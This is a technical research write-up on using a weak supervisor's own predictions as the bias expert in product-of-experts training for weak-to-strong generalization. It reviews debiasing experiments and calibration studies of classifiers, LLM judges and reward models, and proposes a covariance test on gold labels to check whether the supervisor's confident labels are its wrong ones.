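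Large pretrained models can sometimes give the right answers before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on gold labels with prompting on seven language tasks. For the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. On chess puzzles, some large students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without that training, so they had an ability worth preserving. A lower learning rate or a shorter run also preserves that ability, because the labels then change the student less. The bias expert improves on these simpler measures only if it reduces the influence of harmful labels more than that of useful ones, which depends on where the supervisor makes mistakes.

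A student in ordinary weak training may also learn the correct labels first. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a neural-network student with a linear supervisor and no bias expert, and proves that, when data are abundant, there is a stopping time at which the student fits every correctly labelled training example.

### What long training does to the offset

In the hard-label loss, u is a fixed offset added to a quantity that training keeps increasing. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes the same behavior in ordinary cross-entropy, where training without regularization pushes the logits towards infinity because a larger margin always lowers the loss. The loss on a single hard label therefore has no finite optimum, with or without the expert. However confident the supervisor is, the loss keeps falling as the student becomes more certain of the supervisor's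 answer.

The formula for training time shows how slowly this happens. Over a long run, m is close to log t in ordinary training and to log t − u with the expert. Because u is constant and log t keeps growing, the offset matters less and less. The next table follows an undecided student and a supervisor with u = 3.

| Training time | Student's probability for the supervisor's answer, ordinary | With expert |
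|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

To reach a given high probability, the student needs roughly c / (1 − c) times as much training as it would without the expert, where c is the expert's confidence. That is 19 times as much at a confidence of 0.95 and 99 times at 0.99.

A real network does not move each example separately, but researchers have found the same fading with importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight. Once m is large, the hard-label loss is approximately e^(−u) · e^(−m), which is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant weight of (1 − c) / c. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. A weight of 1/256 corresponds to a confidence of 0.996. The weights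 had a large effect early in training, but none after enough passes through the data. Models trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. They found the same fading when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases.

Several proofs explain why, for training data that the model can separate, meaning that it can get every training label right. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study a loss that includes the one above as a special case, with −u as the additive term. They prove that additive terms don't affect a linear model's final decision boundary, which is the one with the widest margin. Their terms vary by class, whereas the supervisor's confidence varies by example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding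 the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, cover weights that vary by example, again for linear models. Any weights within fixed limits lead to the same boundary and change only how quickly the model approaches it, with the distance shrinking in proportion to 1 / log t.

The discount is not quite a fixed weight, since it also depends on m. Relative to ordinary training, it multiplies the gradient by

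(1 + e^m) / (1 + e^(m + u))

At a confidence of 0.95, this factor starts at 0.10 for an undecided student and settles at about 0.05. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that linear models and very wide networks end up close to where ordinary training would have taken them, even if the example weights change during training. Its regression proofs require the weights to settle at positive values, as this factor does. On separable data, ordinary training leads the student to reproduce every weak label, including the wrong ones.

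Regularization can preserve part of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network, restored some of the influence of importance weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The strength of the discount would then depend on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection with the supervisor's reliability.

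Weak-to-strong training is usually much too short for the offset to fade completely. Byrd and Lipton trained their image classifiers for 1,000 passes through the data, while Burns and colleagues made one pass for reward modelling, two for language tasks and five for chess. In runs this short, the discount can change what the student learns first. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart at about step 183, but when the rare digits had larger weights, it could separate all four by about step 70. The product gives larger weights to examples on which the supervisor is unsure, so the student would tend to learn from them first. If the supervisor is calibrated, these are also the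 examples whose labels are most often wrong.

Training in the product is slower even with a deliberately limited expert. He et al. found that their models converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight passes instead of four and their other models for 80 instead of 30. For the language tasks, Burns et al. chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out weak labels. A student trained in the product takes longer to agree with the supervisor, so this rule would probably let it train longer and undo some of the protection.

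### When the student cannot fit every label

The optima derived so far assume that the student can choose its probability for each example separately. Real students apply the same weights to every example, which can keep them from copying all of the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai give an example with two cases, in both of which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. Xu, Yao and colleagues study a related case, in which a very large student learns by a form of linear regression from relatively few weak labels. The student's predictions never fully match its supervisor's, and the student ends up more accurate than the supervisor.

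None of this fixes the soft-label version. Its optimum is a uniform prediction on every example, which a student with limited capacity can reach as easily as a large one. At that optimum, patterns shared between examples have no gradient either. At most, limited training leaves some of the student's original knowledge in place.

With hard labels, the student's limited capacity affects what it learns. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that when a linear model cannot separate the data, weights on the examples permanently change the solution on the part it cannot separate. Suppose the student cannot tell the examples in some group apart and must give them all the same answer. The supervisor labels 70% of the group A, with a confidence of 0.95, and 30% B, with a confidence of 0.60. Ordinary training on these hard labels gives A a probability of 0.70. In product-of-experts training, an undecided student gets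 an average push of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 towards A and 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 towards B. The student settles at a probability of 0.68 for B, and further training does not change this because no single answer fits all the labels.

If the supervisor is calibrated, A is the right answer for 95% of the examples it labelled A and 40% of those it labelled B, which comes to 78.5% of the group. A student trained the ordinary way therefore gives the right answer for most of these examples, while one trained with the product gives the wrong answer. If the supervisor's confident labels were mostly wrong, the result would be reversed.

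## Experiments in which the bias expert was too accurate

No published experiment appears to test the exact proposal, using the supervisor that wrote the labels as the bias expert. The closest studies each lack part of it. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, combine product-of-experts training with distillation, but their teacher is an already debiased model at least as large as the student, and a separate weak model is the bias expert. Adding the teacher's outputs raised ordinary accuracy but barely changed accuracy on examples that break the shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trains students on weak labels, using image datasets with known shortcuts and ten pairs of models. Its remedy is to retrain the student on the examples the student is most confident about, with no expert in the loss. *Trust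 Functions* (2026) lists other changes to weak-to-strong training, such as filtering the labels, combining several supervisors and training a chain of models, but no product of experts.

There is more evidence on the narrower question of what happens to the main model when the bias expert is good at the task. All of it comes from experiments that use gold labels.

### Larger models as experts

Sanh and colleagues repeated their MultiNLI experiment with experts of several sizes, from TinyBERT (4.4 million parameters) to MediumBERT (41.4 million). The main model always had 110 million parameters. The table gives the main model's accuracy, in percent, when trained with the smallest and largest experts.

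| Expert | MultiNLI | HANS, entailments | HANS, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| TinyBERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| MediumBERT | 28 | 3 | 97 |

As the expert grew, the main model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply. With MediumBERT as the expert, it was below the 33% expected from random guessing. The main model reached the 97% in the last column only by rejecting entailment for nearly every pair in HANS, including the true entailments. Its overall accuracy on HANS was about 50%, which is chance. MediumBERT has less than 40% of the main model's parameters, so an expert can be much smaller than the main model and still be too accurate for this method.

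Sanh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the discounting of examples the expert gets right. A better expert gets more of the training examples right with near certainty, so the main model learns little from them. The expert makes fewer confident mistakes, but the examples it gets wrong produce large gradients, so training favors unusual examples at the expense of ordinary ones.

Smaller gradients alone would leave the main model near chance, but overconfidence in the expert could explain why it fell below. Suppose that in a two-class task the expert is right on 80% of a certain kind of example but gives its answer a probability of 0.95. An undecided main model gets an average push of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 towards the expert's answer and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 away from it. It ends up giving that answer a probability of 0.17, although the answer is usually right. The main model may also have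 first memorized the examples the expert got wrong, since they produce the largest gradients, and then applied what it learned from them to ordinary examples.

### Longer training and memorized exceptions

In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) kept the expert small and varied how long it trained. They used three classifiers of about 4 million parameters, one for each class, and combined their outputs into a single expert. The first classifier, for example, only decided whether a pair was a contradiction.

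| Training of the experts | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| 2,000 steps | 83.8 | 68.0 |
| 10,000 steps | 83.3 | 71.0 |
| Three full passes | 82.7 | 72.6 |

With fully trained experts, the main model scored 1.8 points lower on MultiNLI but 10.2 points higher on HANS, which is a good trade. Classifiers this small presumably stay limited however long they train. Jeon and colleagues also add some ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, which softens the discount on examples the expert gets right.

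Jeon and colleagues could still make the experts too strong. One setting controls how heavily the experts' training favors examples that fit the shortcut. When they raised it beyond a moderate value, the main model's accuracy fell on both MultiNLI and HANS, and they suspect that the model was receiving smaller gradient updates. A higher setting makes the experts more biased without making them better at the task, so an expert's confidence alone can reduce the main model's accuracy.

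An expert can also predict the training labels too well because it has memorized them. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) study this problem in image classification in *Diffusing DeBias*. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and about 5% of the training images are exceptions. A biased helper model trained on these images can memorize the exceptions within a few passes. Its loss is then low on every image, so the loss no longer helps identify the exceptions.

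To solve this, they train the helper only on generated images, 1,000 per class. The image generator is trained on the real dataset and mostly reproduces the shortcut. They then freeze the helper and use its loss on the real images to weight them, with the formula from *Learning from Failure*. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 91.6%, compared with 78.0% for the original method. The original also differs in that it trains its biased model alongside the main one, with a different loss.

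*DBR* (2025) also uses a bias-only model, and takes the simpler precaution of training it for one pass on 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

The weak supervisor wrote the labels on the student's examples, so it predicts those labels at least as well as a model that had memorized them. Training the supervisor on a separate set of examples, as in the usual setup, doesn't prevent this.

### Experts that learn something useful

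Sanh and colleagues also tried their method on SQuAD, a dataset in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Answers are scored by F1, which measures how much the predicted answer overlaps with the right one. BERT scored 88.7 with ordinary training and 83.1 with TinyBERT as the expert, a loss of 5.6 points, compared with 3.2 on MultiNLI. Using the expert made little difference on two sets of passages with misleading sentences added. The score rose from 54.0 to 54.9 on one and fell from 58.8 to 58.4 on the other.

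"Learning from others' mistakes: Avoiding dataset biases without modeling them" suggests that TinyBERT learned more useful information in the SQuAD experiments than in the HANS ones, and that removing all of it was therefore a mistake. The evidence is indirect. Adding ordinary cross-entropy back into the loss improved SQuAD scores on both misleading and normal passages, but it reduced the benefit of product-of-experts training on HANS.

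An expert's raw accuracy is a poor guide to how much performance the main model will lose from the expert's discount, because chance accuracy differs between tasks. TinyBERT is right 67% of the time on MultiNLI and has an F1 of only 41 on SQuAD. But a random guess on MultiNLI is right a third of the time, while a random span from a SQuAD passage is almost never the answer, so TinyBERT must have learned a good deal about finding answers to score 41.

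A further test by Sanh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained BERT on SNLI and evaluated it on other inference datasets. With TinyBERT as the expert, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a dataset made from science questions, but fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic test of linguistic skills and from 81.2% to 78.1% on a hard subset of SNLI. That subset consists of pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, on which a debiased model ought to do better.

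### Deleting the examples that the expert gets right

He et al. compare the product with a cruder method that deletes every training example the expert classifies correctly and trains normally on the rest. They tested both methods with the hypothesis-only expert, the word-vector expert, and an expert that uses hand-built features such as word overlap and negation. The table gives accuracy on SNLI in percent.

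| Expert | Expert alone | BERT trained in the product | BERT trained after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8 | 89.8 | 71.2 |
| Hand-built features | 76.7 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| Word vectors | 81.2 | 84.7 | 35.8 |

Both methods lower accuracy more as the expert gets better, and deletion lowers it far more than the product does. With the word-vector expert, deletion left BERT barely above the 34.2% from always guessing the most common label, and two older models fell below it, at 27.1% and 22.2%. The pattern is similar on MultiNLI, where BERT scored 84.5% after ordinary training, 82.1% in the product with the word-vector expert and 54.9% after deletion.

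He and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the smaller amount of effective training data, but that cannot be the main reason for the collapse under deletion. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, and if the word-vector expert is as accurate on the training pairs as on the test set, about 103,000 remain after deletion. Utama and colleagues needed only 2,000 MultiNLI examples to train a moderately accurate expert. The problem is that the words suggest the wrong answer in every remaining example, so the main model learns to discount evidence that is usually sound.

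After deletion with the word-vector expert, BERT's F1 for non-entailment rose from at most 12 to about 65 on each of the three parts of HANS, but its F1 for entailment fell from about 67 to between 5 and 35. The main model had started to treat word overlap as a sign against entailment, much like the model trained with MediumBERT.

Deleting the examples that the expert gets right works well when the expert has learned only the bias. In the experiment where He and colleagues planted a word naming a label in each hypothesis, they also considered an ideal expert that detects only that word. Removing the examples where the word gives the right label leaves a fair sample of the others, and a model trained on that sample did better than one trained normally. Its accuracy dropped when the word was usually right, but only because few examples were left. Training with the hypothesis-only expert worked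 less well on the same data because that expert also learned some legitimate clues, which the main model then could not fully learn.

If the expert is the supervisor and the labels are its own hard labels, the method deletes every example. Sampled labels are worse, because deletion then keeps only the examples whose label differs from the supervisor's top answer, which is two in ten when its confidence is 0.80. In a two-class task, a student trained on those examples would learn to give the opposite of the supervisor's answer, whether or not the supervisor was right.

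### Training sets with no exceptions

He et al. derive that the gradient is zero when the planted word is always right and the expert detects it, but they do not measure this. Later papers have measured how well other debiasing methods work when a training set contains few or no exceptions to the shortcut.

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) removed the exceptions from two text datasets. They grouped examples that a trained model represents similarly and removed those whose label was in the minority in their group. This left 79% of MultiNLI and 82% of QQP, a dataset of question pairs labeled as duplicates or not. They then tested a larger relative of BERT on minority examples from the evaluation data. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

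| Training | MultiNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| Exceptions removed | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| Exceptions removed, with debiasing | 50.7 | 33.1 |

The debiasing method uses the kind of expert that Utama and colleagues proposed, trained on 2,000 examples or fewer, but weights the examples instead of taking a product. It recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Putting back a fifth of the removed examples, without any debiasing, recovered about half.

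Image classification gives a similar result. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park et al., 2026) trained models on four datasets in which every training image follows the shortcut, then averaged their accuracy on test images that follow the shortcut and test images that break it. The method from *Learning from Failure* raised this average from 58.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds, lowered it from 58.7% to 56.9% on a dataset of dogs and cats, and changed it by less than half a point on the other two. On Waterbirds, a later version with a more strongly biased helper raised accuracy on images that break the shortcut from 21.7% to 63.1%, but lowered accuracy on images that follow it from 95.1% to 48.4%, leaving the average lower than with no debiasing.

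Seo and colleagues got much better results by creating the missing exceptions with an image-editing model. The model changed either the shortcut or the class itself, for example by turning a picture of a young woman into one of a young man or an old woman. The averages on the four datasets rose to between 75% and 94%. The editing model contributed information that the original images and labels did not contain.

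A training set with a supervisor's hard labels resembles these training sets, because none of its labels contradicts the supervisor. But the labels used by Reif and Schwartz and by Seo and colleagues were all correct, unlike the supervisor's.

### A deliberately weak expert

At the other extreme, an expert that is bad at the task lowers the main model's accuracy very little. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) trained a model with 14 million parameters on SNLI, using a hypothesis-only expert that is right 45.8% of the time. The main model's accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training, and the share of its predictions that matched the expert's fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect model would match this expert only on the 45.8% of examples that the expert gets right, so the method removed about as much agreement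 as it should.

The paper also gives the expert's accuracy as 57.7%, but that figure does not fit the comparison. The main model is wrong on only 10.9% of the test set, so it would have to agree with an expert that accurate on at least 46.8% of the examples.

Despite its title, the paper does not multiply the two models' predictions. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by a weight proportional to

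1 / c^1.5

where c is the highest probability that the expert gives to any class. This is a gentler discount. In a task with two classes, raising the expert's confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 divides the weight by 2.6. In a true product, the same change divides an undecided model's gradient by 10 if the expert is right. The small loss of accuracy may therefore owe as much to the mild weighting as to the weak expert.

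The weight also ignores whether the expert is right, so the formula would work in the same way if the expert were the supervisor.

### From gold labels to the supervisor's own

The experiments on expert accuracy used gold labels, which made the setting easier. Even so, when the expert was good, the main model often lost several points of accuracy on ordinary test data, and sometimes nearly all of its ability. In natural language inference, better results on HANS partly offset the milder losses. A student that is supposed to do the supervisor's task better, on the same kind of examples, has no such gain to offset its losses.

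The supervisor's top class always matches its own hard labels, even if the supervisor is right only 65% of the time. That accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is a suitably weak expert. TinyBERT was about as accurate on MultiNLI, but it was predicting labels that people had written.

The damage would take a different form, though. An expert can drive the main model below chance, as MediumBERT did, only if some labels contradict the expert's predictions. The supervisor's hard labels always match its own predictions, so on any single example, using it as the expert only weakens the push towards its answer.

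For an undecided student in a two-class task, that push is 1 − c instead of 0.50. If the supervisor is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so the average push equals its error rate. The push therefore shrinks most when nearly all the labels are correct. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time would leave an average push of 0.40, only a fifth below the usual 0.50, so the method would change little. One that is right 75% of the time would leave half of the usual push, and one that is right 95% of the time would leave a tenth.

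## Checking whether the supervisor's confident labels are its wrong ones

Using the supervisor as the bias expert makes the training labels cleaner only if the discount removes a larger share of the weight on wrong labels than on right ones. This happens when the supervisor tends to be more confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones. A few hundred gold labels are usually enough to check this.

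### A test based on covariance

With hard labels and an undecided student, each example pushes the student towards its label with a strength of 1 − c, as derived earlier, compared with a constant 0.5 in ordinary two-class training. These strengths act as weights on the examples. Let e be 1 if a label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let E stand for the average over the training examples. In ordinary training, wrong labels supply a share E[e] of the total push, which is just the supervisor's error rate. With the supervisor as the expert, their share is

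E[(1 − c)e] / E[1 − c]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so this share is the same as

E[e] + Cov(1 − c, e) / E[1 − c]

The discount makes the labels cleaner if the covariance is negative, which means that errors are more common where the supervisor is more confident. The covariance always has the same sign as a simple difference:

mean confidence on right labels − mean confidence on wrong labels

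A calibrated supervisor can never pass this test. Its error rate at confidence c is 1 − c, so the weighted share of wrong labels becomes

E[(1 − c)²] / E[1 − c] = E[e] + Var(c) / E[e]

Variance is never negative, so the share rises unless the supervisor is equally confident in every label, in which case the share stays the same. Such a supervisor can be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't indicate which labels are wrong. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures calibration separately from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

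The table compares two invented supervisors. Each labels 1,000 examples and gets 81% of them right, with a confidence of 0.95 on 600 examples and 0.60 on the other 400.

| | Calibrated supervisor | Reversed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 600 confident labels | 30 (5%) | 150 (25%) |
| Errors among the 400 unsure labels | 160 (40%) | 40 (10%) |
| Plain share of wrong labels | 19% | 19% |
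| Push from wrong labels | 30 × 0.05 + 160 × 0.40 = 65.5 | 150 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.40 = 23.5 |
| Push from all labels | 600 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.40 = 190 | 190 |
| Weighted share of wrong labels | 34.5% | 12.4% |

Using the calibrated supervisor as the expert nearly doubles the influence of wrong labels, while using the reversed supervisor cuts it by about a third. Neither accuracy nor average confidence, which is 0.81 for both supervisors, distinguishes the two.

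Studies of model confidence often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence gives no information about errors. The calibrated supervisor has an AUROC of 0.77 and the reversed one has 0.38. With two confidence levels, the covariance is always negative when the AUROC is below 0.5. With more levels, the two measures usually agree, but the covariance also depends on the size of the differences in confidence.

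A supervisor can be overconfident and still fail the test. Suppose a third supervisor, with the same confidence levels, is wrong on 20% of its confident labels and 45% of its unsure ones. It is overconfident at both levels, but its confident labels are still more accurate than its unsure ones, so the discount raises the share of wrong labels from 30% to 41%. The covariance is positive whenever the error rate falls as confidence rises, however inflated the confidence is.

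Recalibrating the supervisor would not change this. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to a model's scores does not change their AUROC. The common recalibration methods use increasing functions, so they can correct how confident the supervisor is in its labels but cannot reverse the order in which its confidence ranks them.

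If the student's predictions are not uniform, the calculation changes slightly, because each example's weight also depends on those predictions. In ordinary training, the weight is one minus the student's probability for the label. With the expert, it is one minus the product's probability. The expert's discount makes the labels cleaner for that student if wrong labels make up a smaller share of the total weight with the expert than without it. The weights change as the student learns, so the result applies only to the point in training when they were computed.

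### Running the test on a gold sample

The covariance test requires gold labels for a sample of the student's training examples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a similar sample, in which people and a language-model judge assess the same answers, to estimate how often the judge recognizes correct answers and how often it recognizes incorrect ones. The covariance test instead requires the supervisor's error rates at different levels of confidence.

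The simplest version of this check splits the weak labels into a confident group and an unsure group, at a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the gold labels. Researchers then draw 100 examples at random from each group and obtain gold labels for them. Drawing equally from both groups is better than taking one random sample from the whole dataset, because that sample could contain very few unsure labels if the supervisor is nearly always confident.

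If a group's error rate is r, the standard error of an estimate from 100 examples is √(r(1 − r)/100). The next table gives the estimates that the two supervisors would produce on average, and a case in which the reversal is slight. Figures are in percentage points, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| | Error rate, confident group | Error rate, unsure group | Confident minus unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
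| Calibrated | 5 ± 2.2 | 40 ± 4.9 | −35 ± 5.4 |
| Reversed | 25 ± 4.3 | 10 ± 3.0 | +15 ± 5.3 |
| Slightly reversed | 20 ± 4.0 | 15 ± 3.6 | +5 ± 5.4 |

Two hundred gold labels are enough to identify the calibrated supervisor beyond reasonable doubt and the reversed one fairly reliably. The slight reversal is smaller than its standard error, and reducing that error to half the size of the reversal would take about 460 gold labels per group. But a slight reversal also has little effect. With these group sizes and confidences, each point of difference changes the weighted share of wrong labels by 0.44 points, so a 5-point reversal would lower that share by only about 2 points. The 15-point reversal lowers it by 6.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3.

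These standard errors are approximations, and a formal guarantee requires far more gold labels. Afrin and Shihab built a check that rejects a judge's recalibrated scores only when there is 95% confidence that the calibration error exceeds a set tolerance. With 1,024 gold labels, it detected only 13% of the cases that exceeded the tolerance.

The gold sample should exclude examples the supervisor was trained on, since it may have memorized their labels. It should also come from the student's training data rather than a convenient benchmark. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between language-model judges' stated confidence and their accuracy. For one fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters, the average gap was 0.7 points on RewardBench, a fairly easy set of answer pairs, and 26 points on the harder JudgeBench. The judge was overconfident,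 but it was right so often on RewardBench that its confidence looked justified. Afrin and Shihab prove that gold labels from one domain, even combined with unlimited unlabelled examples from another, cannot guarantee calibrated scores in the second domain without further assumptions.

The test also has to use the same probability that enters the product, because a language model can express confidence in several ways that do not always match. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions, of which it answered 91% correctly. The AUROC was 0.96 for the confidence the model stated along with its answer and 0.92 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. That probability averaged only 0.78.

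### Repeating the test within slices

A supervisor that fails the test overall can still pass it on part of the data. Suppose the calibrated supervisor from the first table judges 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and in 100 of them one answer is much longer than the other. On these 100 pairs, the supervisor is usually confident that the longer answer is better, but it is often wrong.

| | Errors, confident labels | Errors, unsure labels | Plain share of wrong labels | Weighted share |
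|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different lengths | 24 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 26% | 17% |
| Other pairs | 6 of 520 | 158 of 380 | 18% | 36% |
| All pairs | 30 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 19% | 34.5% |

The discount would improve the labels on pairs with very different lengths and worsen all the others. The totals match those of a perfectly calibrated supervisor, so a check on the whole dataset would show nothing unusual. Afrin and Shihab found a real pattern of this kind, in which several judges looked reasonably calibrated across eight pooled domains but their calibration varied a lot between domains.

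Researchers can usefully slice the data by properties they can identify without gold labels, such as topic, difference in length, or difficulty, measured by how often the supervisor changes its answer when asked again. They could also examine groups that were rare in the supervisor's training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyzes a regression model with a majority and a minority group. Its theory predicts that the student's gain over the supervisor tends to shrink as the minority's share of the student's data moves away from its share of the supervisor's data.

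Each slice needs its own gold sample, so ten slices with 100 examples in each of the two confidence groups would take 2,000 labels. Testing many slices can also produce false alarms. If confidence had no relation to errors in any of the ten, at least one would still show a reversal of two standard errors or more about one time in five. A slice that shows a reversal should therefore show it again on a fresh sample before anyone relies on it.

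### Evidence from classifiers, judges and reward models

Most published measurements show that models are overconfident but still right more often when they are more confident. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. The models' error rates on 1,273 medical exam questions ranged from 11% to 32%. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, they ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. Repeated runs did not always return the same probabilities, so a test of the supervisor should use the probabilities saved when it wrote the labels.

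A model can be badly overconfident and still usually be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that the decision model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an average gap of 33 points between confidence and accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.81. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same combination in open language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, used as classifiers. Their output probabilities were too extreme but still separated right from wrong answers well.

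Confidence is less closely related to correctness in smaller models, which are closer to a typical weak supervisor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) examined Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before any special training, their confidence weakly predicted whether an answer was right, and the 3-billion model was the most prone to high confidence in wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, discounting confident labels would only slow training and leave the share of wrong labels unchanged.

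Language-model judges vary more. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. For ten of the models, they also report accuracy on verdicts with a stated confidence within 10 points of either end of the 0–100 scale, presumably almost always the top. Subtracting these verdicts from the totals gives the accuracy on the rest.

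| Judge | Right, extreme confidence | Right, other verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 of 133 (83%) | 110 of 217 (51%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 of 151 (54%) | 66 of 199 (33%) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 61 of 311 (20%) | 10 of 39 (26%) |

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B would clearly fail the covariance test. Mistral-Nemo, the least accurate of the 14, shows a reversal of 6 points, but the smaller group has only 39 verdicts, so the standard error is about 7. Mistral-Nemo is therefore confident and usually wrong on these pairs, but there is no good evidence that it is wrong more often when it is more confident.

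A reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores serves as its confidence that one answer is better. *WildReward* (2026) used known preferences to convert these differences to probabilities, and measured an average calibration error of 2.8 points for its reward model on one benchmark. A supervisor that well calibrated would almost certainly fail the test. Other reward models may be less well calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated the models on a public leaderboard that use the standard method of turning scores into preferences, but it plots results for only the ten best calibrated.

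The clearest case of reversal comes from a very small study. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) showed six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual. GPT-4o attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 34 of 42 trials. Across several versions of the task, GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated higher confidence in their wrong matches than in their right ones. Confidence had a weak positive relation to correctness for Claude Fable 5 and no detectable relation for the other two models.

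In Lee's figures, GPT-4o was wrong in about 72% of its matches, its average confidence was 85%, and the correlation between its confidence and being right was −0.27. If these were weak labels and the stated confidence entered the product, the discount would lower the wrong labels' share of the total push by about 6 points, to nearly two-thirds. For Grok 4.5, the reduction would be about 3 points. Even a genuine reversal may therefore do little good, because confidence that varies within a narrow range gives the examples similar weights.

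Lee chose the texts because they contradict a stereotype, so the study shows how a reversal can arise but not how often. The models appear to have relied on formal writing, which usually indicates an older author but in these texts indicated a younger one. A weak supervisor's confidence is most likely to be reversed in slices where a familiar cue misleads in the same way, such as the pairs with very different lengths.

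A reversal is less likely over a whole dataset, partly because of how supervisors learn the task. In the usual setup, the supervisor trains on gold labels with ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. According to Lee, *Know When You're Wrong* found that this kind of fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence, while methods that optimize a reward make models overconfident. Even an accurate supervisor needs checking, because in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

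### Cleaner labels and better students

The test measures how clean the weighted labels are, but a student's final accuracy also depends on which errors it learns. In the linear setting that Li and Cai analyze, a student learns only the errors that its features can represent. They also show that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can be far from optimal, because it can give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would not have learned.

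According to Lang and colleagues, a student corrects the supervisor's mistakes that it cannot fit without making others. This explanation requires wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. Scattered errors easily meet this condition, but errors caused by a shared cue may not, because an example's closest neighbours contain the same cue and have the same wrong label.

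So the discount could help even when the supervisor is calibrated. In the first table, the calibrated supervisor's 30 confident errors supply 3% of the push in ordinary training and 0.8% with the expert, while its 160 unsure errors supply 16% and 34%. If the confident errors all come from one cue and the unsure ones are scattered, the student might avoid learning the cue and average out the scattered errors. The discount would then improve the student even though wrong labels supply more of the push.

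However, errors are harder to average out when more of the labels are wrong. Among 100 similar examples from the unsure group, right labels outnumber wrong ones by only 20, compared with 90 in the confident group. The errors in the unsure group may also be systematic, since a supervisor can have low confidence on many examples for the same reason. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the wrong labels in the gold sample share a topic or an obvious feature, or whether a simple classifier can predict them.

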